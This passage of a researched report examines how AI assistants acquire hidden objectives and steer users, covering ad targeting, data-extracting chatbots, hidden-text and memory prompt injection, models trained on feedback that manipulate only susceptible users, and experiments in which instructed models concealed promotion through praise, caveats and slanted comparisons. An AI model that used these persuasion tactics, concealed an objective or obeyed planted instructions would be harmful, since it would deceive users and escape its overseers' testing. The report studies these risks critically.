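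Records from actual use support parts of the loop. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 people's ChatGPT histories, and found no request from the user to remember anything for 96% of them. Most entries stayed close to what the user had written, but some went beyond it. For example, one person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana.

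Dash and colleagues also suspect that old entries shape new ones. On average, 47% of the words in an entry appeared in the message that triggered it, and 84% appeared somewhere in the user's history, including earlier entries. This is weak evidence, since a longer text will contain more of any entry's words by chance. The study did not examine whether ChatGPT's replies presupposed what it had stored. That step matters most to Kaneko and colleagues.

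### Chatbots built to extract personal information

The assistant in these simulations had no instruction to find out anything about the user, and it asked fewer open questions about the user with memory than without it. A chatbot whose operator wants personal information can seek it far more actively.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with different system prompts. An ordinary chatbot had no special instructions, and a direct one asked for personal details at every turn. A "user-benefit" chatbot answered the person's question before asking for details. A reciprocal one did the same but also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, avoided judgement and promised confidentiality. The models refused to collect personal data until the prompt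 gave them a role such as investigator. Participants learned the purpose of the study only afterwards.

The researchers had expected the user-benefit chatbot to collect the most information, but it did no better than the direct one. Both collected more items of information than the reciprocal chatbot, which collected far more than the ordinary one. However, many of the items were false. The researchers identified 40 people who had given false details, mostly by checking their answers against the recruitment site's records. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or the user-benefit chatbot and only 4 to the reciprocal one, although all three asked for personal details at similar rates. One participant gave the direct chatbot a name and added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons".

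People who used the reciprocal chatbot trusted it as much as others trusted the ordinary one, and none reported discomfort. Someone who wants a profile good enough to exploit would therefore probably prefer it, because it got more truthful answers and aroused less suspicion, although it collected less. More than 90% of people disclosed something to the chatbots built to extract information, including the cruder ones, whereas only 24% did so on a plain form that offered a more personal chat in return for the same kind of data.

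Each participant in the study had one session, and the most common disclosures were mild, such as age, hobbies and country. Participants may also have trusted the chatbots because a university ran them. The reciprocal prompt combined several techniques, so it is unclear which of them worked. A few participants found the borrowed stories inauthentic, but nobody complained about the sympathy.

### Reciprocity and perceived empathy

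*Personally speaking* defines reciprocity between people as answering a disclosure with one of equal intimacy. An assistant has no personal history to reveal, but much less intimate exchanges can still lead users to disclose more. In an experiment by Youngme Moon (2000), a computer displayed a message saying that it could run at 266 MHz but that few people needed such speed, and then asked users about their biggest disappointment in life. These users disclosed more than people who got only the questions.

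In *Disclosure decisions*, Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues (2026) gave 1,276 people one of 27 versions of a questionnaire about matters such as drug use, sexual preferences and illness. People disclosed more when each question came with a justification, and when the most invasive questions came late. A justification gives the person something in return but also explains what the data is for, so its effect can't be attributed to reciprocity alone. The effect of question order matters for assistants because a conversation that moves from a timetable to medication also puts the more invasive topic later, without anyone planning it.

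Users do not always disclose more when a machine discloses more about itself. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* describes the findings as mixed and cites a chatbot whose deep disclosures about itself failed to create intimacy.

Users can also reveal more to a chatbot that seems empathetic without believing that it has feelings. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had experienced a chatbot as empathetic. Almost all regarded the empathy as a programmed imitation, and almost all said that they shared more because of it. One considered the imitation an advantage because confiding in a computer program isn't embarrassing. Another felt manipulated when a chatbot responded sympathetically to his irritation but ignored the error that had caused it. Because the researchers recruited only people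 who had already perceived empathy, and relied on their own accounts, the interviews cannot establish how often empathy increases disclosure. But they help explain why users showed so little resistance to Zhan and colleagues' reciprocal chatbot.

The interviewees felt understood when a chatbot remembered details or suggested a reason for their feelings that they had not stated. Both are what Kaneko and colleagues call mentions, so users may most like the replies that lead them to reveal more. One woman had talked to a chatbot at length about her father's death, and it would recall those conversations and tell her that her feelings made sense. Kaneko and colleagues' instruction would probably not have prevented such replies, because its list covers facts such as age, income and disability but not grief or mood.

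## Who or what gives an assistant a hidden objective

The maker of the vitamin tablets is one possible source of a hidden objective. The operator can also write one into the system prompt, training can produce one that nobody intended, and an outsider can plant one in text the assistant reads. Advertising is the easiest source to study, because the companies that sell it publish their rules and anyone can buy an ad.

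### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go subscription see the ads. Labeled ads appear below ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI is also testing picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

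According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ad system considers the context and intent of the current conversation, the ad's text and landing page, and "context hints", which are the advertiser's descriptions of conversations where its product may be relevant. If the user has personalised ads switched on, the system can also draw on past chats, stored memories and the ads that the user has clicked or hidden. With personalisation off, the user still sees ads, and the system still uses the current conversation to select them. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* adds that general location and device type also remain in use.

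*OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes how OpenAI selects ads for ChatGPT. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its content, and looks for matching ads. A language model also interprets the chat and suggests ads. If several ads are eligible, their order depends on factors including relevance and the advertisers' bids.

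When personalisation is on, the system can select ads using ChatGPT's own replies as well as the user's messages. For example, if ChatGPT guesses in passing that the user finds mornings hard and the user ignores the remark, the guess could still help to select an ad.

### Testing OpenAI's promises

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It says that the ads run on separate systems, that advertisers cannot shape or rank responses, and that by default ChatGPT cannot see which ad the user sees. EconoTimes reports that a failure of the ad service does not delay a reply, which is consistent with separate systems. If the promise holds, these ads do not give ChatGPT a hidden objective, because they are labeled as paid and leave the answers above them unchanged.

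Separate software does not rule out indirect influence, because OpenAI also trains the model that writes the answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model trained to earn advertising revenue. The center raises this as a risk and offers no evidence that OpenAI has done it. Users could not detect such training from the labels, because a slanted answer would carry none.

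OpenAI's account of the data is less complete than its account of the answers. The help page describes ads as based on "information that stays within ChatGPT", but Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, found that advertisers can also use their own data. His outlet, 404 Media, bought two ads and aimed them at conversations about privacy and technology. The same tool accepted lists of email addresses, phone numbers and Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. An advertiser can target the people on a list only if it has at least 25,000 matched users; a shorter list can only be used to exclude people. OpenAI told Cox that it deletes the files after processing, usually within 24 hours, and that being on a list does not by itself cause an ad to appear. The minimum prevents an advertiser from targeting one person by uploading only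 their address, but a large retailer's customer list would easily exceed it.

OpenAI also receives data from other websites. Companies that advertise on ChatGPT install OpenAI's code on their own pages. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, found that ChatGPT creates an identifier tied to the user's account, and that the code returns it to OpenAI along with data on the person's purchases and the products and articles they view. Buchodi reproduced this on a phone and checked it against several months of traffic from 1,029 website addresses. The captured data included a field that recorded consent to analytics, so the link between account and browsing may depend on the user's cookie choices. A test on a phone cannot show whether OpenAI uses the browsing data to choose ads.

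OpenAI also promises that advertisers never receive a user's chats, and neither test contradicts this. But a click can reveal something about the chat. Someone who clicks an ad aimed at conversations about insomnia has probably been discussing sleep, though the advertiser cannot be sure because OpenAI treats advertisers' targeting hints as guidance rather than strict rules.

For the woman with the sick note, the most important promise is that ads will not appear near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. The NYU center doubts that a model can reliably recognise such topics among billions of personal questions. Some advertised products are also closely related to these topics. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news item based on an OpenAI announcement, names WeightWatchers and a wellness brand among the advertisers with good results. A company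 like WeightWatchers could follow the rule by advertising beside a request for low-calorie dinners, though a worry about health may have prompted the request. The woman's question about staying alert in meetings looks equally ordinary. OpenAI's wording covers sensitive topics near the ad, but it leaves open whether a stored remark about bad mornings may help select the ad.

### Sponsored agents and other companies' ads

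OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents in September 2026. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. Before that announcement, MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* described the format and predicted that such an agent would answer questions, recommend products and collect potential customers' details. The user has just clicked an ad, so the business's general aim is not hidden. But someone who has long used ChatGPT as an adviser may trust a sales agent in the same app more than they would a shop's website. The business also receives whatever the user tells its agent.

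Other companies connect conversations and ads differently. Meta announced in October 2025 that from December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its platforms. Such an ad can appear days later in another app, where the user has little reason to connect it with the conversation. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* recounts that Google announced ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, in October 2024. Those ads appear alongside the answer to a search.

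### Instructions in the system prompt

An operator that wants to influence the answer itself can do so with one sentence in the system prompt, such as an instruction to favour the tablets whenever a user mentions tiredness. If the operator is a separate business from the model's developer, the developer, like the user, may not know about the instruction.

Experiments show that models often follow such instructions. In Zhan and colleagues' study, a system prompt alone made ordinary models collect personal information. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark by Kowal and colleagues that measures models' attempts to persuade, whether or not they succeed. One of its prompts tells the model to convince users that cats are better than dogs, and to argue "as if your life depends on it". With prompts of this kind, both commercial and freely downloadable models frequently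 tried to persuade users of harmful claims.

At least one widely used product is publicly known to have had a hidden instruction, although the instruction concerned politics rather than sales. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said that somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation and promised to publish its prompts. Users noticed because the replies were so far off the subject, and they would be much less likely to notice an instruction to describe one brand of vitamins slightly more favourably.

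### Objectives that arise in training

Reading the system prompt does not reveal an objective that the model acquired in training. A developer could train one in deliberately, but training can also reward manipulation that nobody asked for. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models solely to earn positive feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them from the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else, so a test with typical users could have missed the problem.

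Chang and colleagues later asked whether a model would start persuading people without being told to or rewarded for succeeding. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, and removed the instruction to persuade from Kowal and colleagues' 600-claim benchmark. A simulated user expressed doubt about each claim, and another model judged whether Qwen's reply tried to change the user's mind.

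The researchers first extracted the pattern of internal activity associated with a trait, such as being evil or sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree), and added it to the model's activity as it wrote its answers. The model took on the trait but did not reliably try to persuade more often. For most kinds of claim, it tried slightly less often. Even a pattern extracted from 36 pairs of persuasive and unpersuasive replies had little effect.

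Fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's parameters, had a much larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on replies written in an evil persona and another on arguments for harmless, uncontroversial claims. They had removed 280 deceptive arguments from the original 1,294. The table gives the share of claims for which each version tried to persuade the doubting user.

| Kind of claim | Original model | Evil persona | Harmless persuasion |
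| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 70% | 59% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 59% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts, such as kidnapping | 0% | 82% | 4% |

The last column matters most for commercial assistants, because a company might well train a model on honest sales arguments. Chang and colleagues mention models that developers have fine-tuned for online shopping. In their experiment, a model fine-tuned to argue for positions on harmless subjects also did so on conspiracy theories. When a user saw no difference between fresh and bottled juice, the original model acknowledged both sides, while the fine-tuned one insisted that fresh juice tastes better.

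The measure is broad, however. The original model already "tried to persuade" on 91% of harmless factual claims, which may mean little more than telling a doubter that a true claim is true. The measure also counts only arguments for a claim, so a model that argues against a conspiracy theory scores zero. The results come from one small model and one set of persuasive arguments, and no person checked the judging model's decisions. They show that fine-tuning can create a tendency to persuade without anyone choosing the message. They do not show a model acquiring a preference for a brand, or any such effect in a commercial product.

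### Text planted by outsiders

A third party can influence an assistant without access to its prompt or training. When an assistant searches the web, it reads the pages and the user's question as parts of one text, and it may mistake a sentence on a page for an instruction. A seller can therefore add a line telling AI systems to recommend its product, and hide the line from human visitors by making it the same colour as the background. The operator and the user may both be unaware of the line.

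An instruction planted in an assistant's memory can affect later conversations. In early 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were attempting this with buttons that offered to summarise a page with an AI assistant. The link behind the button also contained an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the attempt works, the assistant may favour that company weeks later, in a conversation about something else. The user could find the entry in the assistant's memory, but would have no particular reason to look. Microsoft's report establishes that companies try this, but not how often assistants comply.

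### Leanings that nobody planned

Some biases are unintended. Developers commonly train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and those people are not representative of users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) notes that they are predominantly English-speaking, Western and educated. If 60% of them prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, averaging their judgements produces a model that favours directness for everyone. The paper also cites research in which models, when asked what a wedding looks like, described Western customs and largely ignored others.

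Most of this evidence predates 2025, and newer models may have different leanings. No one is trying to achieve anything with a leaning, so it is not an objective in the ordinary sense. But an assistant trained on far more text about one brand of vitamins than about its rivals may keep recommending that brand, and even the developer may not know that it does.

### Incentives for and against covert promotion

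Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI is targeting ad revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced at the end of August that ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, roughly a hundredth of the 2030 target.

Cost-per-click pricing also gives OpenAI a reason to make ads more persuasive, because it earns nothing from an ad that people see and ignore. One way it could do this is by having answers prepare the user for the ad, which it has promised not to do. Battelle (2026) argues in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* that charging per click lets advertisers compare ChatGPT directly with Google, Meta and Amazon, and that OpenAI will have to change its products if its ads perform worse. By August, most campaigns used either cost-per-click bidding or bidding optimised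 for outcomes.

The main commercial argument against covert promotion is that people value an assistant's advice because they assume it serves their interests. If users discovered a paid slant in one answer, they could reasonably doubt the others, including those nobody had paid for. OpenAI also earns money from subscribers and business customers, who might leave. The company describes users' trust as its "North Star", and its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of trust. It gave no figures, and because the ads were labeled, the result does not show how users would react to discovering hidden ones.

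This deterrent also depends on the chance of being caught. Covert promotion is profitable whenever the extra revenue exceeds the expected loss, which is the probability of discovery multiplied by the loss it would cause. A company with more than a billion users and an established reputation would lose a great deal, and thousands of employees, advertisers and journalists are in a position to expose it. A small operator that puts its own brand on someone else's model has less to lose and attracts less scrutiny. A seller who plants a line of text in a web page risks even less, because the user is likely to blame the assistant.

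## How an answer steers a choice without appearing to

An assistant with a hidden objective, whoever supplied it, has to pursue it in an answer that looks like ordinary advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) lists eleven techniques that models used when recommending books. Six make the favoured book more attractive, and five make the other books less attractive.

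Suppose the woman with the sick note asks for a crime novel to read on the train and mentions that she enjoyed one set in Iceland. Two books, both invented for this example, fit her request. *The Ninth Buoy* is about a detective in a fishing town, and *The Quiet Docket* is about a retired judge who reopens an old case. Both have good ratings, but only the publisher of *The Ninth Buoy* pays the company behind the assistant. The assistant writes: "*The Ninth Buoy* is an unforgettable, utterly gripping thriller. You enjoyed the Icelandic one, and this has the same cold, lonely coast. Everyone seems to be reading it. *The Quiet Docket* is a legal mystery, and some readers may find the middle slow."

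This answer uses five of the techniques. It begins by praising *The Ninth Buoy* more than the catalogue's description does. It then connects the book to what she said she liked, which is personalisation, and cites its popularity as a reason to read it, which is social proof. The other book gets a flat description and a caveat about its slow middle. *The Ninth Buoy* may have an equally slow middle, but the assistant doesn't say so. The table gives the other six techniques.

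| Technique | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| A flattering claim that the catalogue cannot confirm | "Critics credit *The Ninth Buoy* with reviving the sea thriller." |
| A false claim in the book's favour | "It won two national prizes", when it won none |
| Sponsorship presented as a sign of quality | "It's a sponsored pick, chosen for serious crime readers." |
| An unfavourable comparison | "*The Quiet Docket* lacks its atmosphere." |
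| A damaging claim that the catalogue cannot confirm | "The ending let many reviewers down." |
| A false claim against a rival | "Its reviews are mixed", when readers rate it highly |

The woman could check a claim about prizes, but the answer contains hardly anything she could prove false. It is slanted because it treats the two books unequally. To see this, she would need to know how the assistant describes *The Quiet Docket* when nobody is paying to promote *The Ninth Buoy*.

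### An experiment with sponsored e-books

Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, which made that comparison possible. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Of the books they saw, software marked a fifth as sponsored, so a participant unaffected by the promotion had about a 20% chance of picking a sponsored one.

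Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others each talked to one of five models that were among the best available in early 2026. Two were Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2) and three were American (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each time the model searched the catalogue, it received five books, one of them sponsored.

The chatbot came in four versions. In the placement version, the sponsored book came first but kept its original description. In the persuasion version, the researchers told the model to persuade participants to choose sponsored books. The labeled version added a "Sponsored" label to those books and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. In the concealed version, the researchers told the model to persuade participants without letting them notice.

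Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those named books that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placement only | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
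| Chatbot, labeled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no statistically significant difference to the share of participants who chose sponsored books. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised that share from 26.8% to 61.2%, so it changed the choice of about one participant in three. Results for the five models did not differ significantly within any version.

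The 61.2% figure applies to an assistant that promotes the product in the answer itself, so it is a poor guide to the ads that OpenAI currently sells. Those ads are more like the placement version, as long as they stay separate from ChatGPT's answers.

Most participants missed the persuasion because they noticed no bias. Only 22.3% reported any in the persuasion version, but 80% of the books they named were sponsored. In the concealed version, the figures were 14.6% and 68%.

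Some people suspect bias whatever the system does. On the search page, users who reported bias were right about only 24% of the books they named, hardly better than guessing. Given the overall accuracy of 2.9%, this implies that about 12% of search users reported bias. In the concealed version, 14.6% did, which is only slightly more, so a single user's complaint is weak evidence that an answer was slanted.

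Concealing the persuasion made it less effective and harder to detect, in roughly the same proportion. Compared with placement alone, ordinary persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34 percentage points and detection accuracy by 14. Concealed persuasion raised sponsored choices by 14 points and detection accuracy by 6. A small seller with no reputation to lose would probably do better with ordinary persuasion, while a well-known company might accept fewer sales to lower its risk of exposure.

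### Why the "Sponsored" label made little difference

Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the label and warning would reduce sponsored choices. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out an effect. Given the margins of error, the true reduction could be as large as about 12 points, which would still leave the rate far above the 26.8% for placement alone. The two versions were also tested in separate experiments, the persuasion version in January 2026 and the labeled version in February. The researchers recruited both groups the same way but did not randomly assign people between them.

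One reason for the small effect may be that the model used almost the same persuasive techniques with the label as without it. It sometimes also presented the sponsorship as a recommendation. The woman would learn from a label beside *The Ninth Buoy* that its publisher had paid, but not that the caveat about *The Quiet Docket* was part of the promotion.

Detection accuracy was only 35.1%, even though participants could see the labels throughout. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't consider them when judging the chatbot's advice. The wording of the question may also have mattered, because people who were openly warned about promotion might not call it bias. If so, more than 35.1% knew which books were sponsored, and many chose one anyway.

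### How the models played down the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues had three newer models read all 1,207 conversations from the three versions with persuasion to identify the techniques used. They counted a technique only if all three models found it. In the ordinary persuasion version, praise was 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. The gap was 65 points for personalisation, 43 for flattering claims that the catalogue could not confirm, 33 for social proof and 3 for plainly false claims.

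The models added caveats to unsponsored books 55 points more often than to sponsored ones, and described them flatly 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. Similarly, the assistant in the earlier example wrote more about the vitamin tablets than about daylight and walking combined.

In the concealed version, the gap in flat descriptions fell to 8 points and the difference in length to 29 words. The models concealed their persuasion partly by describing the other books more fully. The gap in caveats narrowed less, to 38 points.

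Salvi and colleagues then estimated which techniques went with successful persuasion. In simplified form, their equation is:

P(sponsored choice) = α + Σₖ βₖΔₖ + terms for the version and the model

Here Δₖ measures how unequally the model applied technique k in one conversation. If the model attached a caveat to three of four ordinary books and to no sponsored book, Δ for caveats is 0.75. The coefficient βₖ is the difference in the probability of a sponsored choice between a conversation where Δₖ is 1 and one where it is 0, when Δ for every other technique is the same.

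The coefficient was 20.9 percentage points for caveats, 18.9 for flat descriptions and 11.8 for personalisation. A participant who saw caveats on three of the four ordinary books was therefore about 16 points more likely to choose a sponsored book than one who saw no such difference. Personalisation was the only promotional tactic that significantly predicted the choice of a sponsored book.

Praise may work better than it appears to in the equation, because nearly every sponsored book was praised, which left too few conversations without praise for a comparison. The use of caveats and flat descriptions varied more. These may also have succeeded for a psychological reason, since shoppers are used to sellers praising their own goods, whereas a warning about a product sounds frank. Salvi and colleagues did not test this psychological explanation.

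These figures don't show that caveats caused anyone to choose a sponsored book, because researchers didn't control when the models used them. A reader with vague tastes gives the model many opportunities to say that a book may drag, and is probably also easier to persuade. A reader who wants a particular author gives it fewer opportunities and is likely to choose that author anyway. Caveats and sponsored choices would then occur together even if caveats had no effect. To test whether they do, researchers would have to randomize which conversations could include caveats.

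What counts as a flat description is also somewhat uncertain. The two researchers who developed the categories agreed on this one less often than on any other.

### Participants' reactions to the truth

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take one dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

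The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each version with persuasion, by 3.2 points in the placement version, and by a non-significant 1.2 points among search users. Roughly 35% had kept the book at first, so a 5-point fall means that about one in seven of them gave it up. The fall was as large in the labeled version as in the other two persuasion versions, so participants apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels. Some may also have been reacting to the explanation's description of the study as one of AI manipulation.

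Salvi and colleagues take the similar initial rates as evidence that the models had created real conviction. But the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, and most participants gave theirs up for a dollar. Many evidently cared little which book they got. People with weak preferences are easier to steer and lose less by being steered.

### Advisers with an incentive to mislead

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so participants who followed the chatbot got books that were on average as suitable as the others. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested advisers that worked against the user. They gave 233 people three imaginary decisions each. Some chose products such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug, and others decided how to handle problems such as a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one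 good option and three worse ones, such as a product that tied the buyer to a subscription or, for the personal problems, blaming oneself.

In a study whose final version appeared in *PNAS* in September 2026, participants rated options, discussed them with an AI adviser and rated them again. One adviser tried to help the user. A second had a hidden objective to promote one of the worse options, and a third had the same objective and a list of psychological tactics. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) says the researchers expressed the hidden objective as a score: 100 points if the user preferred the target option, 50 for either of the other bad options and none for the good one.

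In the published version, the hidden objective made the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times as high. Preference for a worse option rose by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 points for personal problems. The advisers with the hidden objective also kept people from finding the good option. According to the 2025 version, participants switched to it in 32% of purchase decisions after talking to the helpful adviser, compared with about 5% after talking to either of the other two. Even with the helpful adviser, more than a quarter of purchase decisions moved to a worse option.

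Giving the adviser the list of tactics did not reliably increase the effect, but it may have made the hidden objective easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 29% of participants mentioned a possible ulterior motive when the adviser had the list, compared with 13% when it had only the hidden objective. For personal problems, both figures were below 10%. Nobody had asked participants about motives, so others may have been suspicious without mentioning it.

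The adviser with the tactics mostly used pleasant ones. In the personal scenarios, it tried to make the user feel good in 46% of its replies and guilty in 5%. It seldom invented facts or claimed that a decision was urgent. This may help explain why 76% to 87% of participants called the two misleading advisers helpful. The honest adviser's ratings were 97.5% for purchases and 87% for personal problems, so in the personal scenarios the misleading adviser without tactics was rated about as helpful as the honest one. A company that monitored only user satisfaction could easily overlook a misleading adviser.

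Each combination of adviser and type of decision had only about 40 participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers also excluded people whose physical or mental health might have made the study distressing, and some of them might have been easier to mislead than the participants. All three advisers had the participant's personality profile, so the study cannot show what tailoring adds.

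### An honest agent with a randomly assigned preference

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied a milder kind of influence on people with relevant expertise in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), describes the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves. The researchers asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

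The analysts had to make four decisions about method and then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists two defensible answers for each decision. For example, the analysts could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, and could weight all farms equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

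For each decision, a virtual coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour, and a hidden system prompt instructed the agent to argue for it. The prompt also instructed the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that answer, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article in a German online publication.

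Analysts chose the agent's answer in 86% of decisions about method, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any explanation, and about half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Both answers were defensible, so these analysts were not wrong to follow the agent. It gave reasons they were qualified to assess, so it was not manipulating them. But the influence was covert, because they did not know that the agent's side had been chosen at random. The agent also rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other answer, and in 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The woman in the *The Ninth Buoy* example would also have got a more balanced answer if she had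 asked for the best reason to read *The Quiet Docket*.

In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of the first number or proposal in a discussion to influence what follows. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

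Herdağdelen and colleagues could not tell whether the analysts were convinced or simply went along. An analyst with only about an hour for the work can sensibly accept a reasonable suggestion if both answers seem equally good. Even so, the explanations would mislead a manager who relied on them to learn how the analyst reached a conclusion.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was much less clear. The agent's preference raised the chance that an analyst would recommend its side by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. However, the four earlier preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that an agent can influence a conclusion without arguing for it, by influencing how the analyst measures success. The 82% result is exploratory and needs confirmation in another trial.

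Fifty people are enough to show that an effect as large as the one on method exists, but too few to measure the effect on recommendations precisely. The study also used only one task and artificial data, and the analysts were new to farming, though not to this kind of analysis. Nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun, so it is a somewhat weaker safeguard than a plan registered in advance.

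The agent may not need a hidden instruction to steer a choice. Without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts who consulted it would probably receive the same advice, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

People also fail to report influences that have nothing to do with AI. In an experiment described in The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced both groups about equally. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. Expertise may make people better at justifying a decision without making them more aware of what influenced it.

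### Ads written into a chatbot's replies

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that wrote ads into its answers. It identified the topic of each conversation, inferred a profile of the user and picked a product at random from ten that suited the topic. It then prompted the model to work the product into the reply.

The 179 participants believed they were assessing the chatbot's personality. They spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some used a chatbot without ads, some received unlabeled ads, and some received ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. The link opened an explanation of why the user had seen the ad.

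In the groups with ads, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant, who had asked for help with a story, did not see the chatbot's mention of Marvel as promotion because it was relevant. The ads also led 27 participants to ask the chatbot about a promoted product, for instance whether a learning service was affordable.

About half of those who received labeled ads did not notice the "Sponsored" link, and fewer than five of the 58 clicked on it. More of them asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. This suggests that people expect to manage ads in the conversation, though a chatbot instructed to advertise may not answer questions about its ads reliably.

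Participants rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful when they contained unlabeled ads than when they contained no ads. Labeling the ads lowered trust and made people less inclined to follow suggestions. A company that measured success by user ratings would therefore have a reason to leave ads unlabeled. Once participants considered the idea openly, many described ads in answers as manipulative or intrusive.

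Tang and Shin (2026) report in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions. But the experiment did not measure purchases, and people are unreliable judges of what influences them. The ads were also unusually frequent, averaging almost eight per conversation. A commercial chatbot with fewer ads might irritate users less and give them fewer chances to notice a pattern.

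### What each experiment hid and measured

The four experiments differed in what they hid from participants, so their percentages do not measure the same thing.

| Task | What the researchers hid | What they measured | People | Who noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing an e-book | The sponsorship and the instruction to promote it, except in the labeled version | The book chosen | 2,012 | 22% reported bias under ordinary persuasion |
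| Deciding on purchases and personal problems | The objective of promoting a worse option | Ratings of four options | 233 | 8% to 29% mentioned a motive without a prompt |
| Analysing farm data | The side assigned to the agent | Methods and recommendation | 50 | Nobody suspected an assigned preference |
| Writing and planning | The purpose of the study and, in one group, the labels for the ads | Opinions of the chatbot | 179 | Most saw brands, fewer saw ads |

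Only Sabour and colleagues measured a shift towards options that were worse for the user, and those choices had no real consequences for participants. Salvi and colleagues measured choices of real products, in this case books, but the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others. Together, the experiments make it plausible that an assistant could persuade people to buy things that are bad for them, although neither showed this.

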